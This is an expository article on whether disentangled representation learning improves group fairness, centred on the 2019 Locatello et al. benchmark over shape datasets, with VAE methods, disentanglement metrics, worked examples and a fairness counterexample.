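# Does disentangled representation learning improve group fairness? Benchmark evidence from 3D shape datasets and its limits

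## Group fairness, factors of variation and the shape datasets

In disentangled representation learning, researchers train a neural network to turn an image into a short vector of numbers, with each property of the scene in its own part of the vector. Object shape might occupy one number and wall colour another. A classifier meets the statistical standard of group fairness when its predictions, or its errors, occur at the same rates in different groups of people. The question connecting the two subjects is whether a classifier depends less on a sensitive attribute, such as gender, when it is built on a disentangled vector than on one that mixes the properties together.

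*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati et al., 2019) examined some 12,600 trained models and found that, on images of simple shapes, more disentangled representations tended to give fairer predictions. This finding rests on assumptions that real data often break. The property the classifier had to predict was statistically independent of the property it had to ignore, which is rare in data about people. The study also measured fairness only by demographic parity, and most of its images were computer-generated.

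### From an image to a prediction

In one image from Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-rendered rooms, a red cube stands on a green floor in front of a blue wall. *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019) lists the six factors of variation that define such an image: the object's shape, its size, the rotation of the camera, and the colours of the floor, the wall and the object. A factor of variation is a property that generates the data and can differ from one example to the next. Each combination of values for the six factors produces exactly one image.

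The image is a grid of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. No single number represents the wall colour, and repainting the wall or turning the camera changes many of them at once. An encoder is a network that compresses this grid into a much shorter vector, called the representation or latent code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, fixed the length of that vector at ten when they trained the models that the fairness study later reused.

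A downstream classifier then takes the ten numbers, not the image, and outputs a label such as "cube". The label it has to predict is the target variable. This two-part design is still standard. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), for example, uses a feature extractor g and a head h, so the prediction for an input x is h(g(x)). Neither part receives the sensitive attribute as an input. The design is appealing because one team can train an encoder without knowing what anyone will want to predict, and other people can then fit small classifiers to its output for many tasks. But the team training the encoder also doesn't know which properties will turn out to be sensitive.

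In a simple example, only object shape and wall colour vary, each measured by a single number, and the code has two slots. A disentangled code puts shape in the first slot and wall colour in the second, so changing the wall colour changes only the second slot. An entangled code might store the sum of the two numbers in one slot and their difference in the other. It contains the same information, since adding the slots gives twice the shape value and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the wall colour value. But changing the wall colour now changes both slots, so a shape classifier has to combine them in the right proportions to cancel it out. If the proportions are slightly off, the prediction will depend partly on wall colour.

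Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of "disentangled", but they share the intuition that changing one factor should change one part of the code. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, distinguish two requirements within this intuition: modularity, which means that each slot of the code carries at most one factor, and compactness, which means that each factor takes up at most one slot. A code that spreads wall colour over two slots that hold nothing else is modular but not compact. This lack of compactness hardly matters for fairness, provided that no other factor shares the slots wall colour uses.

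The word "attribute" can mean different things in disentanglement and fairness research. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls object colour a factor and its values, red or blue, attributes. In fairness research, a sensitive attribute is the whole variable, such as gender or age group, and its values are the groups.

### Two criteria for comparing groups

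Group fairness concerns rates across groups, so a classifier can satisfy it and still misclassify any particular person. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) names two main group fairness criteria: demographic parity, which it credits to Kamiran and Calders (2012), and equalized odds, which it credits to Hardt and colleagues (2016).

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for a loan. In group A, 60 of them would repay; in group B, 40 would. Demographic parity requires the bank's classifier to approve the same share of each group, whatever the repayment figures. Approving 50 from each would do. With ŷ for the prediction and s for the sensitive attribute, the condition is

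p(ŷ = y | s = s₁) = p(ŷ = y | s = s₂)

for every label y and every pair of groups s₁ and s₂.

Equalized odds compares only people with the same true label, so the bank must approve repayers at the same rate in both groups and defaulters at the same rate in both groups. If it approves 54 of the 60 people in group A who would repay (90%), it must approve 36 of the 40 in group B. If it also approves 4 of the 40 people in group A who would default (10%), it must approve 6 of the 60 in group B. The bank then approves 58% of group A and 42% of group B overall, so it fails demographic parity.

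*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses the statisticians' names for these two criteria, independence and separation. Independence requires ŷ to be independent of the sensitive attribute, and separation requires the same within each true label. The two can conflict when groups have different base rates. At this bank, the base rate is the share of a group that would truly repay, and it differs between groups. In the shape datasets the base rates are equal.

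### The unfairness score

Rates in two groups are almost never exactly equal, so a benchmark needs a number for how far apart they are. Locatello and colleagues use total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For distributions p and q over a set of labels, the usual definition is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|.

The total variation distance between p and q is the amount of probability that must be moved between labels to turn p into q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common.

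The unfairness score measures the distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution within each group, then averages over groups:

unfairness(ŷ) = (1/|S|) Σ_s TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)).

Here |S| is the number of groups. Suppose a classifier's predictions split 50/50 between "yes" and "no" overall, 60/40 in one group and 40/60 in the other. In each group, the "yes" and "no" shares both differ from the overall shares by 0.10, and half the sum of these differences is 0.10. The unfairness score is the average over the two groups, which is also 0.10.

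A score of 0 means that demographic parity holds. The score measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate, not from the other group's rate, so the gap of 20 percentage points in the example gives a score of only 0.10. With two groups of equal size, the score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when one group always gets "yes" and the other always gets "no".

Averaging can also hide a badly treated group. With ten equally sized groups, nine with a "yes" rate of 50% and one with a rate of 90%, the overall rate is 54%. Nine of the distances are then 0.04 and the last is 0.36, for an average of 0.072. This is lower than in the two-group example, although one group's rate is 40 points above all the others. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a classifier that outputs "cube" for every image gets a perfect 0.

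So far the score describes one classifier and one sensitive attribute. To rate a whole representation, Locatello and colleagues pair each factor as the target with every other factor as the sensitive attribute, then average the scores. Shapes3D has six factors, which give 30 such pairs. In one pair, the classifier predicts object shape and wall colour is the sensitive attribute, and in another the roles are reversed.

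### The datasets

Five families of images recur in this research. The numbers in the second column say how many values each factor can take.

| Dataset | Factors of variation | Images | Scene | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, size 8, shape 4, camera angle 15 | 480,000 | 3D | rendered |
| Cars3D | car model 183, elevation 4, azimuth 24 | 17,568 | 3D | rendered |
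| SmallNORB | category 5, toy within category 10, elevation 9, azimuth 18, lighting 6 | 48,600 | 3D | photographed |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints with 40 positions each | 1,036,800 in each of three versions | 3D | two versions rendered, one photographed |
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, rotation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 | flat | drawn by program |

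Burgess and Kim (2018) published Shapes3D in *3D Shapes Dataset* as a test set for disentanglement methods. Its factors are simple and clearly defined, and each is controlled by a single setting. For example, the camera angle varies over a 60-degree range in front of the object.

Cars3D consists of renderings of computer-aided design models of cars, seen from 24 directions around the car (the azimuth) and from four heights. It is messier because "car model" is a single factor with 183 values that combines everything that makes one car look different from another. Both Cars3D and Shapes3D are still in use. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026) tests a new method on them.

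SmallNORB predates the disentanglement research that now uses it. For *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, Huang and LeCun (2005) photographed 50 toys with a pair of cameras to support research on recognising objects from their shape. The toys are animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars, and according to NYU, where the project ran, each toy has a uniform colour. The dataset contains 48,600 pairs of pictures, so the 48,600 images that disentanglement papers count correspond to one picture from each pair. The factor "toy within category" has no consistent meaning across the dataset, because toy number 3 among the trucks is unrelated to toy number 3 among the airplanes.

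*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduces MPI3D, a dataset of real and rendered images of a robotic arm holding a 3D-printed object. The team photographed the arm inside a closed rig, with three cameras at different heights and a turntable that changes the background colour. They also rendered the scene in two versions, one crude and one nearly indistinguishable from the photographs. All three versions have the same factors, so researchers can check whether a result from rendered images also holds for photographs. Gondal and colleagues present MPI3D as the first real-world 3D dataset from a controlled environment, though they list SmallNORB as not real-world even though its pictures show physical toys. The 2019 fairness study did not use MPI3D.

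*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is the two-dimensional dataset. Each image shows one square, ellipse or heart. The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but every shape is white, so only five factors vary.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues added three harder variants of dSprites. Color-dSprites gives the shape a random colour. Noisy-dSprites fills the background with random noise. Scream-dSprites uses a random patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as the background, shifts the patch's colours at random, and inverts the pixels the shape covers. In all three, two images with identical values for the five factors can still look different, so an encoder must handle variation that no factor label describes. The fairness study's seven datasets are the original dSprites, these three variants, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB.

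### Independent by construction

For every dataset in the table, multiplying the number of values for each factor gives the number of images. Shapes3D has 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 combinations and one image of each, so no combination is more common than another.

That makes the factors statistically independent. Shapes3D contains 48,000 images for each wall colour, 12,000 with each of the four object shapes, so knowing the wall colour doesn't help to predict the shape.

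Because the factors are independent, each shape is equally common in front of every wall, so a classifier that always named the right shape would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. On such data, an unfairness score above 0 therefore requires mistakes that vary with the wall, such as taking cylinders for cubes more often when the wall is red. In the loan example, by contrast, a flawless classifier would fail demographic parity by 20 points.

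A full grid of factor combinations also simplifies the question of cause, because intervening on the sensitive attribute gives the same answer as sorting records by group. Locatello and colleagues describe their score as a comparison of predictions after such an intervention, which here means setting the wall colour and sampling the other factors at random. In most data about people, the two methods would give different answers because group membership is correlated with other differences.

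Locatello, Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is a special case. They list as limitations that its images are mostly synthetic, that every factor is discrete and uniformly distributed, and that there are no confounding variables (hidden causes that influence two things at once).

### Wall colour in place of a social group

These datasets contain no real people, though SmallNORB includes toy human figures. The "sensitive attribute" is something like wall colour, and an "unfair" classifier is one that predicts "cube" more often in front of red walls than blue ones, although this difference harms no one.

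Researchers accept shape datasets as a stand-in mainly because they can measure disentanglement on them. A disentanglement score requires the true value of every factor for a large set of images, and no one has these values for photographs of people. Gondal and colleagues point out that real-world data are expensive to collect and often lack known factors, so the field turned to toy datasets in the hope that its conclusions would carry over to real data. They mention CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as an alternative, but it allows only qualitative evaluation.

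The grid of combinations also rules out correlations in the data as an explanation for unfair predictions. A hiring model that favours men may be reproducing a pattern in past hiring decisions. Shapes3D has no pattern linking shapes to walls, so if predictions of shape vary with the wall, the cause must be the encoder or the classifier. An experiment can isolate this problem, though it is narrower than discrimination in society.

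The encoder in the fairness study trains on images alone, and the classifier trains on the encoder's output and the target. Neither receives the wall colour, which the researchers look up only afterwards to compute the score. Locatello and colleagues compare this to cases where an organisation doesn't record sensitive variables for privacy reasons. A lender that keeps no record of ethnicity, for example, can't train a model to disregard it, and would benefit greatly from a representation that made predictions fairer without that record. In this one respect, wall colour is a reasonable proxy for an unrecorded social category, because the method would treat both the same way.

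A factor such as wall colour is a poor proxy for gender or ethnicity, because it is unrelated to anything else in the room, whereas gender and ethnicity go along with differences in income, schooling and appearance that a model can pick up. Newer studies tend to test both kinds of attribute. *CAD-VAE* (2025) uses digit colour, the fur colour of cats and dogs, and gender in photographs of faces as sensitive attributes. It evaluates its classifiers on both equalized odds and demographic parity.

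## How disentangled representations are learned and scored

All the encoders in the 2019 fairness study were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs an encoder with a second network trained to reconstruct the image from the code. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) lists generative modelling, semi-supervised learning and representation learning among its uses. The original design has no explicit mechanism for separating factors, so researchers modified it in several ways and needed scores to test whether the changes worked.

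### Inside a variational autoencoder

Given an image x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each slot of the code z. These define a bell curve for each slot, so the encoder assigns the image a distribution over possible codes, written q(z|x), instead of a single code.

The VAE draws one code at random from the cloud and passes it to the second network, the decoder, which outputs a prediction for every pixel. If the cloud is wide, the decoder receives noisy values and can redraw the image only roughly. Training adjusts both networks together to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the images:

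E_{q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder gives the original pixels a high probability. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It compares the encoder's distribution for the image with the prior p(z), a fixed distribution in which every latent variable is independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

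For one slot with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). If a slot ignores the image, it can keep mean 0 and variance 1 for every picture, and its penalty is 0. If it encodes a red wall with mean 2 and variance 0.01, its penalty is about 3.8. Storing a property therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

After training, researchers set the decoder aside. They usually take the vector of means as the representation and drop the variances.

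### How six methods encourage separation

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, an extended version of their 2019 benchmark paper, compare six modifications of this objective. Most of them are easier to understand after splitting the VAE's penalty, averaged over all images, into two parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

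I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the image. The aggregate posterior, q(z), is the distribution of codes pooled over all images. The code's dimensions are independent in the prior, so pulling q(z) towards the prior also pulls them towards independence.

β-VAE multiplies the whole penalty by a number β greater than 1:

E_{q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

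This limits how much information fits into the code and pushes the slots towards independence. AnnealedVAE limits capacity more gradually. It replaces the penalty with γ|KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|, where γ is a large weight, and raises the target C from zero during training. The idea is that a network with very little capacity will first store the factor that most improves the reconstruction, and can then add the other factors one at a time as capacity grows.

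FactorVAE and β-TCVAE leave the VAE's penalty as it is and subtract a multiple of the total correlation:

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) ⋯ q(z_d)).

This compares the pooled codes with how they would be distributed if the d slots varied independently, and it is 0 exactly when they do. Kim and Mnih, who proposed FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), argued that β-VAE's extra penalty on I(x; z) might be neither necessary nor desirable, since it removes information about the image. Calculating total correlation exactly takes too much computation, so FactorVAE estimates it by training another network to distinguish real codes from fake ones that combine slots from different images. If the network can't distinguish them, the slots are close to independent. β-TCVAE instead estimates total correlation directly from random samples, with a slight bias.

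DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II also constrain the aggregate posterior, but only through its covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of slots varies together. They push this table towards the identity matrix, where every slot has variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0. DIP-VAE-I applies the constraint to the means and DIP-VAE-II to the sampled codes. Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. For example, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) note in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that a variable and its square can be uncorrelated, although the variable determines its square.

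In the experiments by Locatello and colleagues, the methods mostly made the slots of the sampled codes uncorrelated. But downstream classifiers receive the means rather than the samples, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE a stronger penalty substantially increased the total correlation of the means. Sampling noise can hide this correlation. Suppose the means of two slots each have a variance of 0.1 across images and a covariance of 0.09, so their correlation is 0.9. If sampling adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each slot, the covariance stays at 0.09 but each variance rises to 1, so the correlation between the sampled values is only 0.09. DIP-VAE-I, which constrains the means directly, kept the total correlation of the means low.

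### Why images alone don't identify the factors

Even if the slots are perfectly independent, they may not correspond to the factors. *Disentangling by Factorising* warns that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentangling.

If two independent factors follow the same bell curve, plotting one against the other gives a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the cloud looking exactly the same, and the new coordinates are again independent bell curves. But each new coordinate is a scaled sum or difference of the two factors, as in the entangled code for shape and wall colour described earlier. A decoder that first rotates the coordinates back will produce exactly the same images, so both codes fit the data equally well, and collecting more images will not help to choose between them.

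Locatello and colleagues proved a general version in 2019. Take any two or more continuous, independent factors z. There are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every output depends on every factor:

∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The factors don't have to follow a bell curve, because the proof converts each one into a convenient distribution, rotates them together, and converts them back. The theorem doesn't cover discrete factors like those in the shape datasets, but a similar problem arises there, because any reshuffling of the 480,000 factor combinations in Shapes3D leaves them all equally common.

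Specialists had reason to expect this result, because Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar one in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent signals from a mixture. The theorem concerns methods that must work for arbitrary data, so a method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, match how the images were produced. One such assumption in the VAE is that the noise in each slot is independent of the noise in the others. Rotating a cloud of noise that is wide in one slot and narrow in the other breaks this assumption, so some rotations suit a VAE better than others. However, the axes that suit it best are not guaranteed to be "shape" and "wall colour".

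### Choosing a model without labels

In practice, it is hard to know which trained model to use. For each dataset, Locatello and colleagues trained 1,800 models, using every combination of six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. Because of this seed effect, a model trained with a poor setting often scored higher than one trained with a good setting.

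Quantities that researchers can compute without labels, such as reconstruction error or total correlation, were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also used labels to choose a setting, then tried that setting with a new seed. It did at least as well as a random setting in 81.9% of trials when the dataset and score stayed the same. This fell to 59.6% when the dataset changed and to 52.7%, only slightly better than chance, when both changed.

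This weakens the case for using these methods where nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute. A lender could train 50 encoders on unlabelled data, and some might separate ethnicity from everything else, but the lender would have no reliable way to tell which ones.

*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets, even when the labels were imprecise. For Shapes3D, that range would be 48 to 2,400 images. Another option is to train on pairs of images that share some factors.

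### Six disentanglement scores

Two of the six scores in the fairness study, BetaVAE and FactorVAE, have the same names as the methods they were introduced with. Both scores require known factor values and control over the images, because researchers hold one factor fixed while the rest vary.

To compute the BetaVAE score, researchers pick a factor at random, such as wall colour, and draw two batches of 64 images that all have the same wall colour. They pair up the images, take the absolute difference between the two codes slot by slot, and average over the 64 pairs. If wall colour has its own slot, the average difference in that slot is close to zero. A linear classifier then predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

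The FactorVAE score needs only one batch at a time. Researchers find the slot that varies least within the batch, relative to its usual variance, and a majority vote over many batches links each slot to a factor. The score is again the accuracy in identifying the fixed factor. Julka and colleagues point out that random votes would still score above 0.

The other four scores start from a table that relates every factor to every slot. For the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), each entry is the mutual information between one slot and one factor. The calculation takes the two slots that are most informative about a factor and divides the gap between them by the factor's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the factor is. It then averages over the K factors:

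MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z₍₁₎; v_k) − I(z₍₂₎; v_k)] / H(v_k).

Here v_k is a factor, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the most and second most informative slots for it. Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) is similar but uses prediction instead of mutual information. It takes the two slots that best predict a factor on their own and averages the gap between their prediction scores over all factors.

Modularity also uses the mutual information table, but it scores each slot separately. A slot that is informative about only one factor gets 1, and the score falls as the slot's information about other factors approaches its information about its main factor.

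DCI Disentanglement is one of three measures that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Researchers fit gradient-boosted trees, a classifier that adds up many small decision trees, to predict each factor from the whole code. They record how important each slot is for each prediction. If p_ij is the share of slot i's importance that goes to factor j, then

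D_i = 1 − H(p_i) = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log p_ij,

with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. D_i is 1 if the slot serves one factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The final score is a weighted average of D_i, with each slot's share of the total importance as its weight. The formula is still current. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

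MIG and SAP mainly measure compactness, while the other four metrics mainly measure modularity, which is more relevant to fairness. DCI Disentanglement correlated most strongly with lower unfairness.

### A worked example

Suppose the object is a cube or a ball and the wall is red or blue, with all combinations equally common. Each factor then has an entropy of 1 bit. The code has three slots, and the table shows the mutual information between each slot and each factor in bits. To keep the arithmetic short, the same numbers serve as the importances for DCI Disentanglement, though in practice these would come from the trees.

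| Code | Factor | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | shape | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Clean | wall colour | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | shape | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | wall colour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

MIG uses the gap between the two highest values in each row. In the clean code, the two slots most informative about shape carry 0.9 and 0.1 bits, a gap of 0.8. Wall colour has the same gap, so MIG is 0.80. In the mixed code, both gaps are 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 bits, so MIG is 0.30.

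DCI Disentanglement gives each column, or slot, a score D. In the clean code, slot 1 helps predict only shape and slot 2 only wall colour, so both get D = 1. Slot 3 is equally important for both factors, so it gets 0. Each slot is then weighted by its share of the total importance, which is 2. Slots 1 and 2 account for 0.9 each and slot 3 for 0.2, so the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The overall score is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90.

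In the mixed code, two thirds of slot 1's importance goes to shape and one third to wall colour. The entropy of this split is 0.918, so D = 0.082. Slot 2 has the reverse split and therefore the same D, while D for slot 3 is again 0. With the same weights as before, the score is 2 × 0.45 × 0.082, or about 0.07.

The mixed code scores only 0.07, even though slots 1 and 2 are each twice as informative about one factor as about the other, because the entropy of a two-to-one split is already close to the maximum. Without the weights, a plain average over the slots would lower the clean code's score from 0.90 to 0.67, because the nearly empty slot 3 would count as much as the others. *LatentVerse* (2026), which describes a framework for evaluating representations that combine several types of data, specifies the weighted version. Modularity uses a plain average and gives the clean code 0.67 and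 the mixed code 0.50, so it separates the two codes far less than DCI Disentanglement does.

Which of two trained models ranks higher can depend on the score. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D whose codes look about equally well separated. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI Disentanglement score of 0.77, while the other has a lower MIG, 0.33, but a higher DCI Disentanglement score, 0.94. Across all their models, most scores correlated with one another, strongly on some versions of dSprites and mildly on other datasets. Modularity was the main exception.

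### Entangled codes that score high

Mahon and colleagues identify two ways that scores can miss entanglement in a code. One is that most scores match each factor to its most informative slot without checking whether another factor has been matched to the same slot. Their example uses squares and circles in blue and yellow. The first slot is 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow circle, and random for the other two combinations, so it predicts both shape and colour with 75% accuracy. The second slot is pure noise, so these scores match both factors to the first.

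Now suppose the second slot improves and predicts shape with 70% accuracy. The code is closer to disentangled, since each factor could have its own slot if the first slot lost its information about shape. But the gap between the two best slots for shape has narrowed, so MIG falls from about 0.19 to 0.13. Mahon and colleagues calculate that DCI Disentanglement and SAP fall too.

The other problem is information that exists only in combinations of slots. Suppose two slots each contain a 0 or a 1, and the wall is red exactly when they differ. Together the slots determine the wall colour, but either one alone has zero mutual information with it. MIG, SAP and Modularity all examine slots one at a time, so they can miss this leaked information, though a nonlinear shape classifier could still use it.

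Mahon and colleagues propose two replacements. Both first assign each factor its own slot. Single-neuron classification measures how well that slot alone predicts the factor. Neuron knockout removes the slot, trains a neural network on all the others, and measures how much accuracy drops. A small drop means the other slots still contain the factor. Both measures were better than the older scores at predicting whether a classifier could recognise new combinations of familiar features, such as a yellow circle after training on yellow squares and blue circles.

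In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial codes with known properties, so any wrong score had to come from the measure rather than from training. When they mixed the factors linearly and added slots, DCI Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 slots per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the codes remained entangled. They also tested the mean correlation coefficient, a popular score outside the six, on pure noise, where it reached 0.83 with half as many slots as samples.

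These failures probably matter less for the shape benchmarks. Shapes3D models have ten slots for six factors, or about 1.7 per factor. Joshi and colleagues found that all the measures still separated entangled from disentangled codes at two slots per factor. The benchmarks also use thousands of images to score ten slots. Both problems are more serious for large pretrained models, which can have thousands of slots. However, Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors like those in the shape datasets.

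### Useful codes that score low

A low MIG score can mean just that a factor takes up more than one slot. If slots 1 and 3 each hold 0.5 bits about shape and nothing else, and slot 2 holds only wall colour, then no slot mixes factors and DCI Disentanglement is 1. But the gap for shape is zero, so MIG is 0.5. Julka and colleagues consider this penalty too strong and propose the Exclusivity Disentanglement Index (EDI), which has separate parts for modularity, compactness and how much the code captures overall. For each slot or factor, EDI takes its largest entry in the table and subtracts the root mean square of its other entries, so all entries count, not just the top two.

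Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, object to requiring that factors line up with slots. They compare codes for circles that vary in size and shade. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, size and shade vary along perpendicular directions, but neither direction lines up with a slot. Standard metrics rate this code as completely entangled. A skewed code scores higher because it partly lines up with the slots, even though it cannot represent the largest light circles or the smallest dark ones.

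An alternative metric, Importance-Weighted Orthogonality, measures whether different factors vary along perpendicular directions, wherever those directions point. A related metric, Importance-Weighted Rank, is higher when each factor depends on only a few directions. Across six datasets and six types of model, both correlated more strongly with performance on downstream tasks than MIG or DCI Disentanglement did. That is a good reason to prefer them if the aim is accuracy. For fairness, a rotated code's low score on MIG and DCI Disentanglement may be justified, because a classifier using that code still has to cancel out the factor it isn't predicting.

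Scores can also be low because the code contains almost no information about the image. MIG and SAP typically peak at a moderate β and collapse when β is larger. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) explains this using a simplified VAE with only linear relationships and normal distributions. It proves that for any β above 1, training pushes the encoder towards ignoring the image. All mutual information values then go to zero, and so do the gaps between them. The decline is less abrupt in deep networks.

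Vu and colleagues add a second reconstruction penalty, with its own weight λ, to keep information in the code. On dSprites, Shapes3D and the photographed version of MPI3D, this penalty kept disentanglement scores stable over a much wider range of β. A low disentanglement score can therefore accompany very unfair predictions or, when the code carries no information, useless predictions that satisfy demographic parity.

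### Scoring models outside the shape datasets

Despite these criticisms, researchers still report the older scores, including in robotics. *GDLAM* (2026) uses Modularity, MIG and DCI to evaluate a model that learns robot actions. The seven factors are six dimensions of the robot hand's movement and the state of its gripper.

Most photographs don't come with a complete list of factors, but some of their properties are easy to change. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) use this to test large pretrained models in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*. They train a small network to predict one property, such as colour saturation, from a model's representation. Then they alter another property of the image, such as brightness, and measure how much the error increases. If the representation separates the two properties, the error should hardly change.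 This is similar to testing whether a prediction of shape changes when the wall colour does, and it doesn't require images of every combination of factors or a match between factors and slots.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, models with similar downstream performance differed considerably on this test. For SimCLR, a model trained to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image, changing the brightness disrupted predictions of saturation, but changing the saturation had little effect on predictions of brightness. The unfairness score for a representation averages over both directions, so it would not reveal this difference.

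## Why separating factors could make predictions fairer

In the setting that Locatello and colleagues study, the target variable y and the sensitive attribute s are independent, as object shape and wall colour are in Shapes3D, so the data give a classifier no reason to treat groups differently. Together with other factors, y and s determine the image x through an unknown process that the paper calls the mixing mechanism. Neither the encoder nor the classifier receives s during training.

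Earlier methods for learning fair representations mostly used labels for the sensitive attribute. Locatello and colleagues see a possible advantage in working without these labels. If a representation made predictions fair with respect to every independent factor, it might also prevent biases that nobody knew to look for.

### How a classifier can come to depend on s

Two independent variables can become dependent once something they both influence is known. Suppose part of an object appears as a grey patch in a photograph. The object could be pale and in dim light, or dark and in strong light. Someone who learns that the light was strong can conclude that the object is dark, even though the object's shade and the lighting are independent. A classifier that predicts "pale" from the brightness of the patch will output "pale" more often in well-lit rooms.

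The rest of the image might show how strong the light was, and a classifier could use this to correct its prediction. But Locatello and colleagues point out that the mixing mechanism may be too complicated for a trained classifier to undo. Training also rewards only accurate predictions of y and doesn't separately penalize the influence of s.

### The theorem and its counterexample

According to Theorem 1 of the fairness study, a classifier whose predictions follow the true probabilities exactly, p(ŷ | x) = p(y | x), can still violate demographic parity when x mixes y and s. The study calls such a classifier perfect, but it isn't always right. If an image leaves a 30% chance that y = 1, the classifier outputs 1 with 30% probability.

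The proof is a counterexample in which the whole "image" is a single bit:

x = min(y, s), where y and s are each 0 or 1.

A medical test could work like this, with y for the disease, s for the patient's group and x for the test result. The test detects every case in group 1 but never reacts in group 0. If y and s are both fair coins, there are four equally likely combinations:

| y | s | x | Chance that y = 1, given x |
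|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x = 1, y must be 1. If x = 0, three combinations remain and y is 1 in one of them, so p(y = 1 | x = 0) = 1/3.

In group 0, x is always 0, so the classifier outputs 1 for 1/3 of the group. In group 1, x is 1 for half the group, and the classifier outputs 1 for all of them. It also outputs 1 for 1/3 of the other half, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The disease is equally common in both groups, yet positive predictions are twice as common in group 1.

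The coins don't have to be fair. If p(y = 1) = b and p(s = 1) = q, both strictly between 0 and 1, the same steps give

p(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − p(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) = b(1 − b) / (1 − bq),

which is always positive. Locatello and colleagues get there by contradiction: they assume demographic parity and derive that b would have to be 1.

In practice, a classifier usually outputs the more likely label instead of drawing one at random. With fair coins, it outputs 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1. Group 0 then never gets a positive prediction, while group 1 gets one in half of cases. Accuracy rises from 67% to 75%, but the unfairness score also rises, from 0.17 to 0.25. All the remaining errors are in group 0, where the classifier misses every case of the disease.

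### The argument for separate slots

Now suppose that the code has two parts, r_y and r_s. The first depends only on the target and the second only on the sensitive attribute. Since y and s are independent, r_s is independent of y and r_y taken together, so it cancels out of the best prediction:

p(y | r_y, r_s) = p(y, r_y) p(r_s) / [p(r_y) p(r_s)] = p(y | r_y).

The best classifier on this code can therefore leave out r_s and use only r_y. Because r_y has the same distribution in every group, the classifier's predictions satisfy demographic parity.

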